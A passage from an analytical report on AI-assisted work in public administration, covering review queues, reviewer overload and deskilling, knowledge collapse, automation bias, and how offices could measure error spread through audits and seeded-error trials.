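Going from 80 to 95 cases a day adds 0.15 days to the average delay, and going from 95 to 99 adds another 0.8 days. At 100 cases a day, the team has no spare capacity to make up the time it loses whenever it briefly runs out of cases. At 110, the backlog grows by ten cases a day.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula to AI-assisted work:

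average wait before review = load / (1 − load) × average review time × variability

Load is the amount of work arriving divided by the team's capacity. The variability factor is 1 for the team above and would be 0.5 if every case took the same time.

The formula shows how AI drafting can reduce the average time per case and still lengthen the wait. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a case takes an hour by hand, with little variation. An AI draft takes half an hour to check, but 15 per cent of drafts contain an error that escapes the check and needs a long repair later. Including repairs, a case takes 0.85 hours on average. If a case arrives every two hours, switching to AI drafts raises the average wait from 33 to 42 minutes, because the occasional long repair delays the cases behind it. If nine cases arrive every ten hours, the team is close to its limit and the time saved matters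 more, so the wait falls from about five hours to three.

AI can also help an overloaded team keep up, but only up to a point. When 1.1 cases arrive an hour, a team working by hand falls further behind, but it can keep up if it sends more than 61 per cent of cases through AI. At 1.2 an hour, it can't keep up even if it sends every case through AI. Both results depend only on how much human time each case takes, not on how fast the AI system writes.

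### How reading less hides an overload

Staff can stop a backlog from growing by spending less time on each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites evidence from patent offices that when a promotion reduces the hours examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

This can happen even when reviewers are conscientious. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so a reviewer with a long queue passes the safest-looking drafts unread and reads the others faster. In one calculation, when drafts become riskier and the queue lengthens, the lowest risk at which reviewers check a draft rises from 11 to 33 per cent. They would then pass a draft unread even if they thought it had a 30 per cent chance of containing an error. The inputs are invented, so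 the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real office.

Reviewers catch fewer errors when they spend less time reading each case. In the earlier example, with a κ of 8 and an uptake probability of 0.25, R reaches 1 when the catch rate falls to 50 per cent. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors at 100 cases a day and handle any increase by spending less time on each case. If the catch rate falls in proportion to reading time, R reaches 1 at 160 cases a day. If reviewers find most of the errors in the first minutes of reading, as Bartolucci and Vivo assume, R may not reach 1 until about 230 cases a day. In both scenarios, managers would see more cases closed and no backlog.

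### Separating overload from error spread

Russo proposes two comparisons to tell these explanations apart. Both involve finding the onset point, the level of work at which a measure of failure chosen in advance starts to rise sharply. Russo wrote them for code repositories, but they also apply to offices.

| Offices compared | If errors are spreading | If reviewers are overloaded |
|---|---|---|
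| Different networks, equal review capacity | Failures take off at different workloads | Failures take off at the same workload |
| Equal networks, different review capacity | Failures take off at the same workload, unless capacity changes q | The office with more capacity can take on more work before failures take off |

The first comparison also requires the offices to have similar workloads and crossing probabilities. The exception in the second comparison matters because reviewers with more time probably catch more errors, which lowers q. Both explanations then predict that the better-staffed office will hold out longer, so researchers would have to measure q in each office to tell the explanations apart.

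Russo points out that both explanations can be true, since overload can raise q while the network determines how many routes an error has. Suppose a second office has the same uptake probability but a κ of 3. Even if its reviewers stopped reading, R would be only 0.75, and the average cascade in the idealised model would be four errors. Overload would let more mistakes through in both offices, but they could keep multiplying only in the first. Hiring reviewers would help either office, but splitting a heavily used template would help the first far more than the second.

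Russo has not yet run these comparisons. A ministry could make the first comparison between offices that have similar staffing but share templates to different degrees. It would do better to assign the sharing arrangements at random.

### A model of collapsing skill

An office can relieve an overload by hiring staff or waiting for a quieter month. Skill takes longer to restore, and some researchers argue that it could vanish abruptly. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this abrupt loss using two variables, people's skill and the share of tasks they delegate to AI, each ranging from 0 to 1.

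The first equation describes how people's skill changes through learning and forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they do themselves. They learn fastest at middling levels of skill and very slowly when they have almost none. They forget in proportion to both their skill and the share of tasks they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate too, and less when their own advantage over AI is large enough to outweigh that social pressure.

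The equations have two stable states, one in which people are fully skilled and delegate nothing, and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything. If AI ability is below 1, the level of a fully skilled person, the starting point determines which state people end up in. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In Park and colleagues' model, better AI corresponds to the richer food supply.

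In simulations of 100 people, the threshold was an AI ability of about 0.85. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when AI ability was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 with an AI ability of 0.85, 0.16 with 0.90 and 0.05 with 0.95.

### Where the figure of 0.85 comes from

In the equations, the fully skilled state stays stable until AI ability reaches 1. The simulations add random variation, which Park and colleagues say tips people into dependence at a lower AI ability. But the simulations also start everyone at a skill of about 0.8 with a tenth of tasks delegated, which probably matters at least as much. When the researchers started the equations at a skill of 0.95 and 2 per cent delegation, skill stayed near 1 for every AI ability below 1. An office of experts and an office of trainees would therefore become dependent at different levels of AI ability.

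Park and colleagues set the model's forgetting rate using evidence from four fields:

| Field | Decline used | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions |
| Endoscopists using AI | 21% | 12 weeks |
| People using satellite navigation | 30% | 3 years |
| Pilots using autopilot | 38% | About 20 years |

Each calibration sets one rate from one decline, so it would have fitted perfectly whatever the decline had been. A straight line or any other curve with one adjustable rate would fit just as well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits can't test the model. Two of the figures are also poor measures of lost skill, because the pilots' figure is the share who failed a test of awareness and the navigation figure is an estimate based on a correlation.

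Their own index of AI ability raises another difficulty. It divides AI scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law by expert human scores, then averages the results. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025. If 0.85 were a real tipping point for professional work, skills would have been at risk of collapse since 2023. Finding them intact today would not refute the model, because nobody knows how many months one simulated step represents in an office. Without that timescale, the threshold is of little use for forecasting. The index is also too imprecise to locate a threshold, since a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would cut its score to 0.83.

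The paper's claim that the loss is practically irreversible seems to rest on a miscalculation. It estimates that people with no skill would need about 2,000 steps without AI to regain half of full skill. The estimate assumes they keep learning at their slow initial rate, but in the first equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation with the paper's numbers gives about 92 steps. Losing 99 per cent of full skill takes about 150 steps of complete delegation, so relearning in this model isn't much slower than forgetting. People stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating while AI is better than they are.

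Practice without AI helps preserve skill in the model. With an AI ability of 0.9, requiring one day in five without AI raises final skill by 92 per cent, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. Keeping more than half of full skill requires two days in five without AI.

### What school scores can show

Park and colleagues' main test uses maths scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model explains about 95 per cent of the variation in these scores. But it uses the share of people with internet access as a stand-in for delegation, and students may use the internet to do homework, watch lessons or play games. All the scores also date from before ChatGPT's launch. Park and colleagues accept that the data can't show that technology caused the decline.

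The comparison with simpler models is also less favourable than it looks. Exponential curves and straight lines fitted the scores slightly better, but Park and colleagues prefer their own model because it has only three adjustable numbers, against 16 for the exponential curves and 30 for the straight lines. However, the countries began at very different levels, so their model presumably starts each one from its own score. The count of three leaves out those starting points, while the other counts include them.

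Newer results from the OECD, which runs PISA, cover the first years of chatbots. Between 2022 and 2025, average scores across 35 member countries fell by 9 points in maths and 14 in reading, and did not change in science. Twenty points is roughly a year of learning, according to the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*. The OECD also reports that maths scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries over the decade to 2025, but by only 8 elsewhere.

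The decline is real and large, but it began long before chatbots. In the averages that Park and colleagues use, maths scores had already fallen by 17 points between 2018 and 2022, a period that included the pandemic. Changes since 2022 also vary by subject and country. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that US reading scores fell by 14 points while maths scores did not change significantly. The OECD reports that science scores rose in the UK, Türkiye, the Slovak Republic and Costa Rica. Students may delegate more reading than science, which could explain part of the pattern, but national averages can't show whether scores fell most among the students who delegated most.

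### When better advice reduces shared knowledge

People can also lose shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need both general knowledge, such as how the law treats irregular earnings, and knowledge of the particular case. A caseworker who puts effort into a claim learns about both. Knowledge of the case helps with that decision, and the general lesson adds slightly to what all caseworkers know. Caseworkers have little reason to consider this second benefit when deciding how hard to work on a claim, because most of it goes to others.

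Accurate AI advice about a particular case gives people less reason to make the effort themselves. They make better decisions today but add less to shared knowledge, which also goes out of date as the world changes. In the basic model, more accurate advice of this kind lowers the long-run level of shared knowledge whenever it replaces people's effort and the AI system adds too little general knowledge to make up for it. An AI system that helped offices pool what their staff had learned could have the opposite effect, because better pooling raises shared knowledge in the model.

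Shared knowledge collapses completely only if effort is also very sensitive to its reward. In the model, effort must fall by more than 4 per cent when its reward falls by 1 per cent, which is an elasticity above 4.

This figure comes from the case where knowledge is already scarce. If knowledge falls to a hundredth of its previous level, the reward for effort falls to a tenth, because advice about a case is less useful to people who understand little of the law. The effort needed to maintain the remaining knowledge falls to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 3, people's effort falls only to a thousandth, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, their effort falls to a hundred-thousandth, which is too little, and the remaining knowledge is gradually lost.

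If the elasticity is above 4 and AI advice is moderately accurate, a community can settle at either a high level of shared knowledge or none, depending on where it starts. Once accuracy passes a second threshold, the community ends up with none wherever it starts, so a small improvement in AI could eventually cause a large loss of shared knowledge.

An elasticity above 4 is high, because a 10 per cent cut in the reward for effort would then reduce effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as minimum years of training, make effort less elastic. A benefits office that required caseworkers to write their own reasons for each decision might therefore lose some shared knowledge without risking collapse. The model also assumes that advice about a case is worthless without general knowledge. If an AI system's advice were good enough to follow blindly,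 decisions could stay accurate after the staff had forgotten the law, but nobody in the office could check them.

Training new reviewers may be a more immediate problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people become expert reviewers by doing routine junior work, so automating that work reduces the future supply of reviewers. An office could maintain the skills of all its experienced reviewers and still not have enough people to replace them when they retire.

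### What happened to doctors' skills

The best field evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible polyps on a screen while a doctor examines the bowel. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or the season could account for some of the fall.

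In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
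| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group performed significantly differently after using AI than before, but this doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The fall in Poland was six points.

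The Polish study also measured how doctors worked without AI while they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured how they worked after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after people stop using AI. Doctors who expect a screen to alert them may look less carefully on days without AI, and that habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The Polish arrangement is probably more relevant to a benefits office, because its staff would go on using AI for most cases.

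Other studies found no loss or an improvement. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady and the best doctors improved faster than before, though they may have improved with experience anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that AI can teach as well as replace practice.

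The design of the tool may matter as much as how often people use it. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students practised with GPT-4, then took an exam without it. Students with unrestricted access scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without GPT-4. Those whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such loss.

### Whether reviewers stay alert

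Reviewers with enough time and skill can still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine and accept its suggestions even when they are wrong. Park and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 42 per cent of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. Park and colleagues don't report how many physicians made the same mistakes without the AI's advice, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the error came from trusting the AI.

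Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, a pattern called approval fatigue. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers use careless approvals to train later systems.

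This account is plausible, but much of the evidence on AI agents is users' own reports. It doesn't show how many more errors a reviewer misses after a week or a year of approving mostly correct drafts. The patent result is stronger evidence that review gets worse, but it concerns reviewers having too little time rather than losing attention.

An office could distinguish overload, inattention and lost skill by slipping old cases with known errors into reviewers' normal work, then changing the workload and the use of AI. If only one of the three were lowering the catch rate, the results would look like this:

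| Test conditions | Overload | Inattention | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal workload, AI advice shown | Low catch rate | Low catch rate | Low catch rate |
| Light workload, AI advice shown | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low |
| Light workload, no AI advice | Recovers | Recovers | Stays low |

The test in the last row needs to run for more than a day or two, because the Polish study suggests that careless habits can persist when the AI system is off. Reviewers also must not know which cases are tests. If they do, they will probably slow down and read carefully, so the test will detect only lost skill.

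## Estimating the inputs from records and trials

An office could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping old cases with known errors into their normal work. A forecast also needs the share of work that AI does, the uptake probability, the links between documents, the depth of checks and the repair time. An office that has never measured these has to start from figures collected for another purpose.

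### How much of the work AI does

AI saturation is a share of work, but the nearest official statistics count the people who use AI. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Makridis, reports Gallup polling from the last quarter of 2025 in which 43 per cent of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 21 per cent used it daily or several times a week. *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the two figures were about 50 and 28 per cent in Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees in all sectors.

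Another survey found a much higher figure, with 74 per cent of 3,335 public servants in ten countries using AI (Euronews, 2026). Google sponsored that survey (Castro, 2026, *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*). It covered different countries from Gallup's and may have used different questions, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

The UK's Civil Service People Survey measures time saved instead. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the autumn 2025 survey drew 343,961 responses, and that 27 per cent of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The figure was 57 per cent at the science and technology department but only 22 per cent at the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Carer's Allowance. An hour is less than 3 per cent of a full-time week. Time saved is also a poor guide to how much work AI does, because an official who carefully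 checks every AI draft may save no time. The figure could also rise because staff had started approving drafts unread.

None of these figures can be converted into AI saturation. Take an office of 100 caseworkers in which 21 use AI every day. If they use it only for emails, AI drafts none of the office's decisions. If they use it for every decision and each finish twice as many as their colleagues, AI drafts 35 per cent of them. Surveys of firms have the same limitation. The UK government's latest, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), covers the percentage of staff who use AI, the business areas that use it and how often.

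Government inventories count AI uses rather than users, and a system that handles ten claims a week would count the same as one that handles every claim in the country. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses in 2025, up from 1,757 in 2024, but had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The think tank Brookings found that 17 uses at the Social Security Administration, about half the agency's total, support service delivery and benefits processing.

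Inventories also grow when agencies report more fully. NASA's list grew from about 18 uses to 425, which accounts for about a fifth of the government-wide increase. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told the news site FedScoop that the overall rise probably reflects both better reporting and new uses, as well as NASA's increase. Inventories also omit unofficial use. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) interviewed 31 people in eight public administrations and found that civil servants often try out commercial AI tools outside official channels.

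An office could estimate its AI use more accurately by drawing 400 finished decisions at random and recording who or what drafted, decided and reviewed each one. This would give separate figures for drafting, deciding and reviewing, each with a margin of error of at most five percentage points. The figures would be too low if staff didn't feel safe admitting to unofficial AI use.

### What counts of caught errors leave out

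Courts provide the best public record of AI errors. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total reached 1,398 in early May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, the latest count given by Vaquill, a legal technology company.

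The total tripled in just over nine months, but the database grew by about five decisions a day both before and after early May. A running total can only go up, so a record total is no evidence that errors are becoming more common.

Even the daily figure depends on how many errors people catch. If courts and opposing lawyers catch 40 per cent of 250 false citations, the database gains 100. If they catch 80 per cent, it gains 200, and errors appear to have doubled although only the checking has improved. Researchers can't calculate the catch rate from the database, because it omits the errors that everyone missed.

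Counts also depend on what the compiler includes. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, reports that he had collected 100 UK entries by late October 2026, but some are only suspected or disputed. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales. The two counts don't conflict, because they cover different places and periods and use different rules. Some entries may not involve AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a Nebraska case that another tracker listed as an AI failure, although the lawyer denied using AI to write the passage and the court did not establish where the passage's two fictitious citations came from.

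False citations are easier to catch than errors in other official documents, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports concern that social workers' use of AI transcription is affecting the integrity of documents used in family courts. A parent who reads a wrong account of a meeting may have no recording to compare it with, so a low count of such errors would be weak evidence that they are rare.

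The court records show that officials sometimes take up false citations. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. To estimate the probability of uptake from such cases, a forecaster would also need to know how many false citations judges and arbitrators read but didn't use. Dividing the known cases of uptake by 2,184 would probably give far too low a figure, because a case never enters the database if a judge adopts a false citation and nobody notices.

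Tests on a fixed set of questions avoid this problem because the researchers know how many errors were possible. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools invented material at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A forecaster would still need to know how often lawyers copy the errors and how often someone catches them. Experiments on AI agents come closer to measuring how often errors are copied, but Xie and colleagues' adoption rates varied so much with the arrangement of the agents that a forecaster can't simply apply one to an office.

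### Appeals, overrides and audits

Public bodies don't always collect the figures that forecasters would want. Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that a Cambridge review of AI in the justice system found that its performance was being measured by efficiency, not by whether it helped people with their legal problems. Appeals and staff overrides are more closely related to errors, but each combines two quantities that forecasters need to separate. The table gives two invented explanations for the same record.

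| What the office records | Explanation | Decisions still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal overturns 1% of all decisions | 2% are wrong, and half of those affected appeal | 1% |
| Tribunal overturns 1% of all decisions | 10% are wrong, and one in ten of those affected appeals | 9% |
| Staff override 2% of AI recommendations | 2.5% are wrong, and staff catch 80% of these | 0.5% |
| Staff override 2% of AI recommendations | 10% are wrong, and staff catch 20% of these | 8% |

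In the invented benefits office, 8 per cent of the 4,500 decisions were wrong, but the tribunal overturned only five, or 0.1 per cent. If those five were the only appeals, claimants won 100 per cent of them. Neither the share of decisions overturned nor the share of appeals won is close to the office's true error rate.

AI may also change how many people appeal. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how people without lawyers are turning to AI for legal help. If AI makes an appeal easier to write, appeals could rise while decisions stay as accurate as before. The additional appeals would then expose more of the existing errors, which would be an improvement.

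A random audit can tell the explanations apart. The two offices both have 1 per cent of their decisions overturned, but an auditor who re-decided 200 unappealed cases from each, using the evidence and the law, would expect to find about two errors in the first office and 18 in the second. Targeted audits are less useful for this. The Carer's Allowance review could find errors in about one case in eight, but it covers only cases that the faulty guidance may have affected, so that ratio can't be used as an error rate for other benefits.

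The same kind of audit can test whether staff are overriding the right recommendations. An auditor would need to check both accepted and rejected recommendations, since some overrides replace a correct recommendation with a mistake. Moon and Boudreaux note that there are no widely accepted measures of how far human decision-making has eroded, so two agencies that publish override rates may not count the same thing.

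An office can estimate a catch rate without knowing every error by giving the same files to two reviewers who work separately. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The first reviewer caught 20 of the second's 30, which suggests a catch rate of 67 per cent and a total of about 60 errors, ten of which both reviewers missed. This method overestimates the catch rate if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so two copies of the same AI model would be a particularly bad choice. If the files also contained 40 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the first reviewer's true catch rate would be 40 per cent.

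Review time is easier to record than the catch rate, but an average can hide cases that were barely reviewed. A reviewer who spends an hour on one case in ten and approves the rest almost instantly averages about six minutes a case, the same as a reviewer who spends six minutes reading every case. An office should therefore look at the full distribution of times. Even then, a long time might only mean that a file was left open while the reviewer was away.

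### Counting links, checks and delays

Records of copying and citations in a document system can be used to estimate κ, the mean excess degree. Russo's figures from November 2026 are still the best current ones. Counting only shared program code reduces the pooled κ from 107.6 to 25.7, so the choice of which files to count changes the threshold about fourfold. The data also leave out changes written by people, which would have added links.

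κ is harder to estimate from a sample than an ordinary average is. In an office with 1,000 documents, where one template has 400 links and every other document has four, the true κ would be about 39. A random sample of 100 documents would miss the template nine times out of ten. The estimated κ would then be 3, and the estimated threshold would be 33 per cent instead of 2.6 per cent. An office should therefore search its whole system for heavily used documents before it samples the rest.

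Where r and c are measured matters for a similar reason. Russo shows that if errors cross more easily at well-connected nodes, averaging the crossing probability over nodes underestimates the branching ratio. Tests should instead sample links at random from the whole network, because these links lead to a popular template as often as errors reach one.

The obvious proxy for check frequency and depth is a record of which sources a reviewer opened before approving a decision. But opening a source doesn't prove that someone read it, and a reviewer who knows the law well may not need to open anything. Formal declarations are even weaker evidence. UNC Law Library mentions a change to a US state's court rules that requires filings to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist. If every filing carried such a declaration, the recorded check frequency would be 100 per cent, even if some lawyers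 signed without checking. Planting an error a known number of steps back would be a better test, because only a check that went back that far could find it.

Automatic checks can also seem more thorough than they are. Software can confirm that every cited case exists without testing whether the case supports the argument. An office using such software would check very often for invented cases but perhaps never for misused ones, so it should record a separate check frequency for each.

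The average time between an error and its correction is hard to calculate because uncorrected cases have no end date. Suppose the five successful appeals in the benefits office each took two months. Averaging only these corrected cases would give a delay of two months. But on the day before the audit, the other 355 wrong decisions had been standing for about 4.5 months on average. Dividing the total time that all the wrong decisions had stood by the five corrections gives about 320 months, so at that pace the average error would have lasted 27 years. This estimate assumes a steady rate of correction, so it works badly when repairs come in batches, as they did when the audit corrected all the remaining errors together.

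A recorded correction may not fix the error. In January 2026, lawyers in the Delaware case Leiske v. Kidd filed a corrected brief the day after their opponents pointed out invented quotations. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyers had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Masnick reported another case in June 2026 in which the corrected brief contained more fake cases. A log of filing dates would show a prompt correction in both cases.

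### Planting errors on purpose

Existing records rarely show whether one error caused another. If two decisions contain the same mistake, the second caseworker may have copied it from the first decision or misread the law independently. In a seeded-error trial, researchers plant an error and follow it, so they know where it started and how many chances it had to spread.

The benefits office could add test claims for fictitious people to its normal work. It would put a harmless but recognisable error, such as a slightly wrong method of averaging earnings, into an old test decision, then give caseworkers new test claims for which that decision is an obvious precedent. Half of the new claims would come with a correct version of the old decision. If 28 per cent of drafts contain the error when the precedent is wrong and 3 per cent contain it when the precedent is right, the wrong precedent raises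 the error rate by about 25 percentage points.

The researchers would save each draft before anyone reviewed it, because uptake happens before review. If caseworkers have 200 chances to copy an error and copy it 50 times, the uptake probability is 25 per cent. If reviewers then catch 20 of those 50 copies, the catch rate is 40 per cent. The remaining 30 copies, out of the original 200 chances, give a crossing probability of 15 per cent.

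Next, the researchers would repair the original decision, update everything that automatically draws on it and count the remaining errors. Of the 30 errors that passed review, perhaps 12 are in letters that load the rule from the original each time someone opens them, so repairing the original corrects them. The other 18 remain because they are in decisions with the rule written into the text. By Russo's definition, only those 18 errors crossed, which lowers the crossing probability to 9 per cent. With a κ of 8, the branching ratio is then 0.72 instead of 1.2. Until someone repairs the original, though, the 12 letters can also mislead people.

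The 50 copied errors are too few to measure the catch rate well, since the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Researchers could plant more errors directly in drafts, but planted errors may be easier to spot than those a caseworker found convincing enough to copy. Researchers should also plant errors in the kinds of cases where real ones occur, since spreading them evenly across cases can make the catch rate look too high.

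An AI drafting system that searches old decisions could find a planted error in a test file and copy it into a real claim. The office would therefore have to keep the test files out of that search or run the whole trial in a separate copy of the system. It would also need to list every planted error and do a final search to remove them.

### Why Russo's pilot measured nothing

Russo tried to measure the crossing probability in real software projects. The pilot used 20 pairs of changes by AI agents, half in Python and half in TypeScript. The changes in each pair had been open at the same time and had modified the same file. Russo planned to rebuild the program as it stood before the changes, plant a small fault, such as a wrong arithmetic operator, in the part that the first change had modified, and then add the second change. He planned to run the project's own tests with and without the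 fault. A measurement was valid only if the tests passed without the fault and the fault was still there after the second change.

| What happened | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The repository was no longer public | 1 |
| The first change did not touch the chosen file in the rebuilt program | 2 |
| The two changes would not combine | 3 |
| None of the five types of fault fitted the code | 7 |
| The planted fault clashed with the second change | 3 |
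| The tests failed even without the fault | 2 |
| The project had no tests that would run | 2 |
| Valid measurement | 0 |

Russo reconstructed 17 pairs and planted a fault in seven, but obtained no valid measurement. In many of the 17, the first change had modified only lists of imported code, type declarations, settings or single lines, so there was nowhere to plant the intended faults. Russo did not count the two projects without working tests as measurements. Nothing in them could have caught the fault, so a successful crossing was an assumption of the protocol rather than an observation.

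The result shows only that this method seldom produces a measurement, and it is no evidence that faults seldom cross. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 17 per cent. Even at that rate, 400 valid measurements would take about 2,375 of the 2,578 pairs Russo had available.

Even a larger pilot could not have tested whether an agent would build the planted fault into its own code, because the second change was a recording of work that an agent had already finished. That agent could not respond to the fault as the second agent did in Russo's billing example. Replaying old work can still show whether a fault survives next to another change.

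Russo therefore proposes a trial with live agents, which nobody has run yet. Each agent would update its copy of a program after someone had merged a faulty change, then complete a task that depended on the faulty part. The researchers would repair the original fault and run hidden tests on the agent's own code. For comparison, some agents would receive a correct program, and others a task that used the same file without depending on the fault. Six kinds of fault, two programming languages and ten repetitions would give 120 trials for each agent and condition, enough to detect a rise in faulty work from 5 to 20 per cent about 97 per cent of the time.

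An office could run a similar trial with caseworkers, but they would have to work on new claims, because a recording of their old decisions would have the same flaw as the pilot.

### How precise the estimates must be

A trial large enough to detect copying may still be far too small to locate a threshold. In the earlier worked example, the branching ratio reached 1 when 75 per cent of reviews were AI-assisted. The table changes one input at a time.

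| Change to the example | AI-assisted share at which R reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| None: κ = 8, r = 0.25, catch rates of 80% unaided and 40% AI-assisted | 75% |
| r = 0.30 | 54% |
| r = 0.20 | Never |
| κ = 9 | 61% |
| κ = 7 | 93% |
| AI-assisted catch rate of 35% | 67% |
| AI-assisted catch rate of 50% | 100% |
| Unaided catch rate of 75% | 71% |
| Unaided catch rate of 85% | 78% |

If caseworkers copy 30 per cent of the errors they encounter, the office reaches the threshold soon after half of its reviews become AI-assisted. If they copy 20 per cent, R is only 0.96 even when every review is AI-assisted, so an error can't keep spreading. The unaided catch rate matters much less, because few reviews are unaided near the threshold.

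An office that knew r was either 0.20 or 0.30 could find out which by giving caseworkers about 200 separate chances to copy a planted error. It would conclude that r was 0.30 if they copied 50 or more, and 0.20 if they copied fewer. Whichever value was true, the office would reach the wrong conclusion about 5 per cent of the time. Comparing two offices is harder because both figures are uncertain. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 0.20 and 0.30, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 290 chances in each office.

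If caseworkers copied 50 of the 200 errors, the estimate of r would be 0.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.31. The critical share of AI-assisted review could then be as low as 51 per cent, or there might be no critical share. To narrow the interval to between 0.24 and 0.26, the office would need about 7,200 errors, and the critical share could still lie anywhere between 70 and 80 per cent. These ranges assume that the office knows κ and both catch rates exactly, which it wouldn't.

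These numbers are also valid only if the chances are independent. If 20 caseworkers each had ten chances, and any two results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the formula for the effective number of reviewers would make the 200 chances worth only about 105 independent ones. An AI drafting system could go through thousands of tests cheaply, but repeating the same claim with the same model would add much less information than testing new claims.

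Checking whether errors are currently dying out takes far less data than finding the critical share. Researchers could choose where to plant errors by sampling links at random, let normal work continue and count how many new errors each one produced after review. This measures R directly, without separate estimates of κ, r and c. If the true R is 0.8 and every document has eight onward links, 100 planted errors would give a margin of about 0.17 either way, which is usually enough to show that R is below 1.

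The test needs many more planted errors when a few documents have most of the links. In the earlier example, where one link in ten led to a template with 80 onward links, the office would have to plant about 900 errors to get the same precision. It could save effort by testing the template separately, since errors planted in the other documents cannot spread. It would have to repeat the test as AI took over more of the work, because an R of 0.8 today is not a direct measurement of R after the next rollout.

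## Comparing the models with real failures

A model that leaves out something important can give a wrong forecast even if an office measures every input exactly. Researchers have tested network models mainly on power grids and online sharing, where records are much better than in public administration. Inquiries into large administrative failures trace who knew about an error, when, and what they did about it, so they can serve as a rougher test.

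### Two networks that need each other

The best-known model of sudden collapse has two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them and run on their electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, give every node in one network a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main group in its own network. Losing a few power stations can cut off others from the main group, which shuts down their partner computers. That splits the computer network and shuts down more power stations. The failures go back and forth until they stop or nothing is left.

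The table applies their results to very large random networks.

| | One network alone | Two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average degree needed for a large working group | 1 | About 2.46 |
| Random loss of nodes that destroys a network with an average degree of 4 | 75% | 39% |
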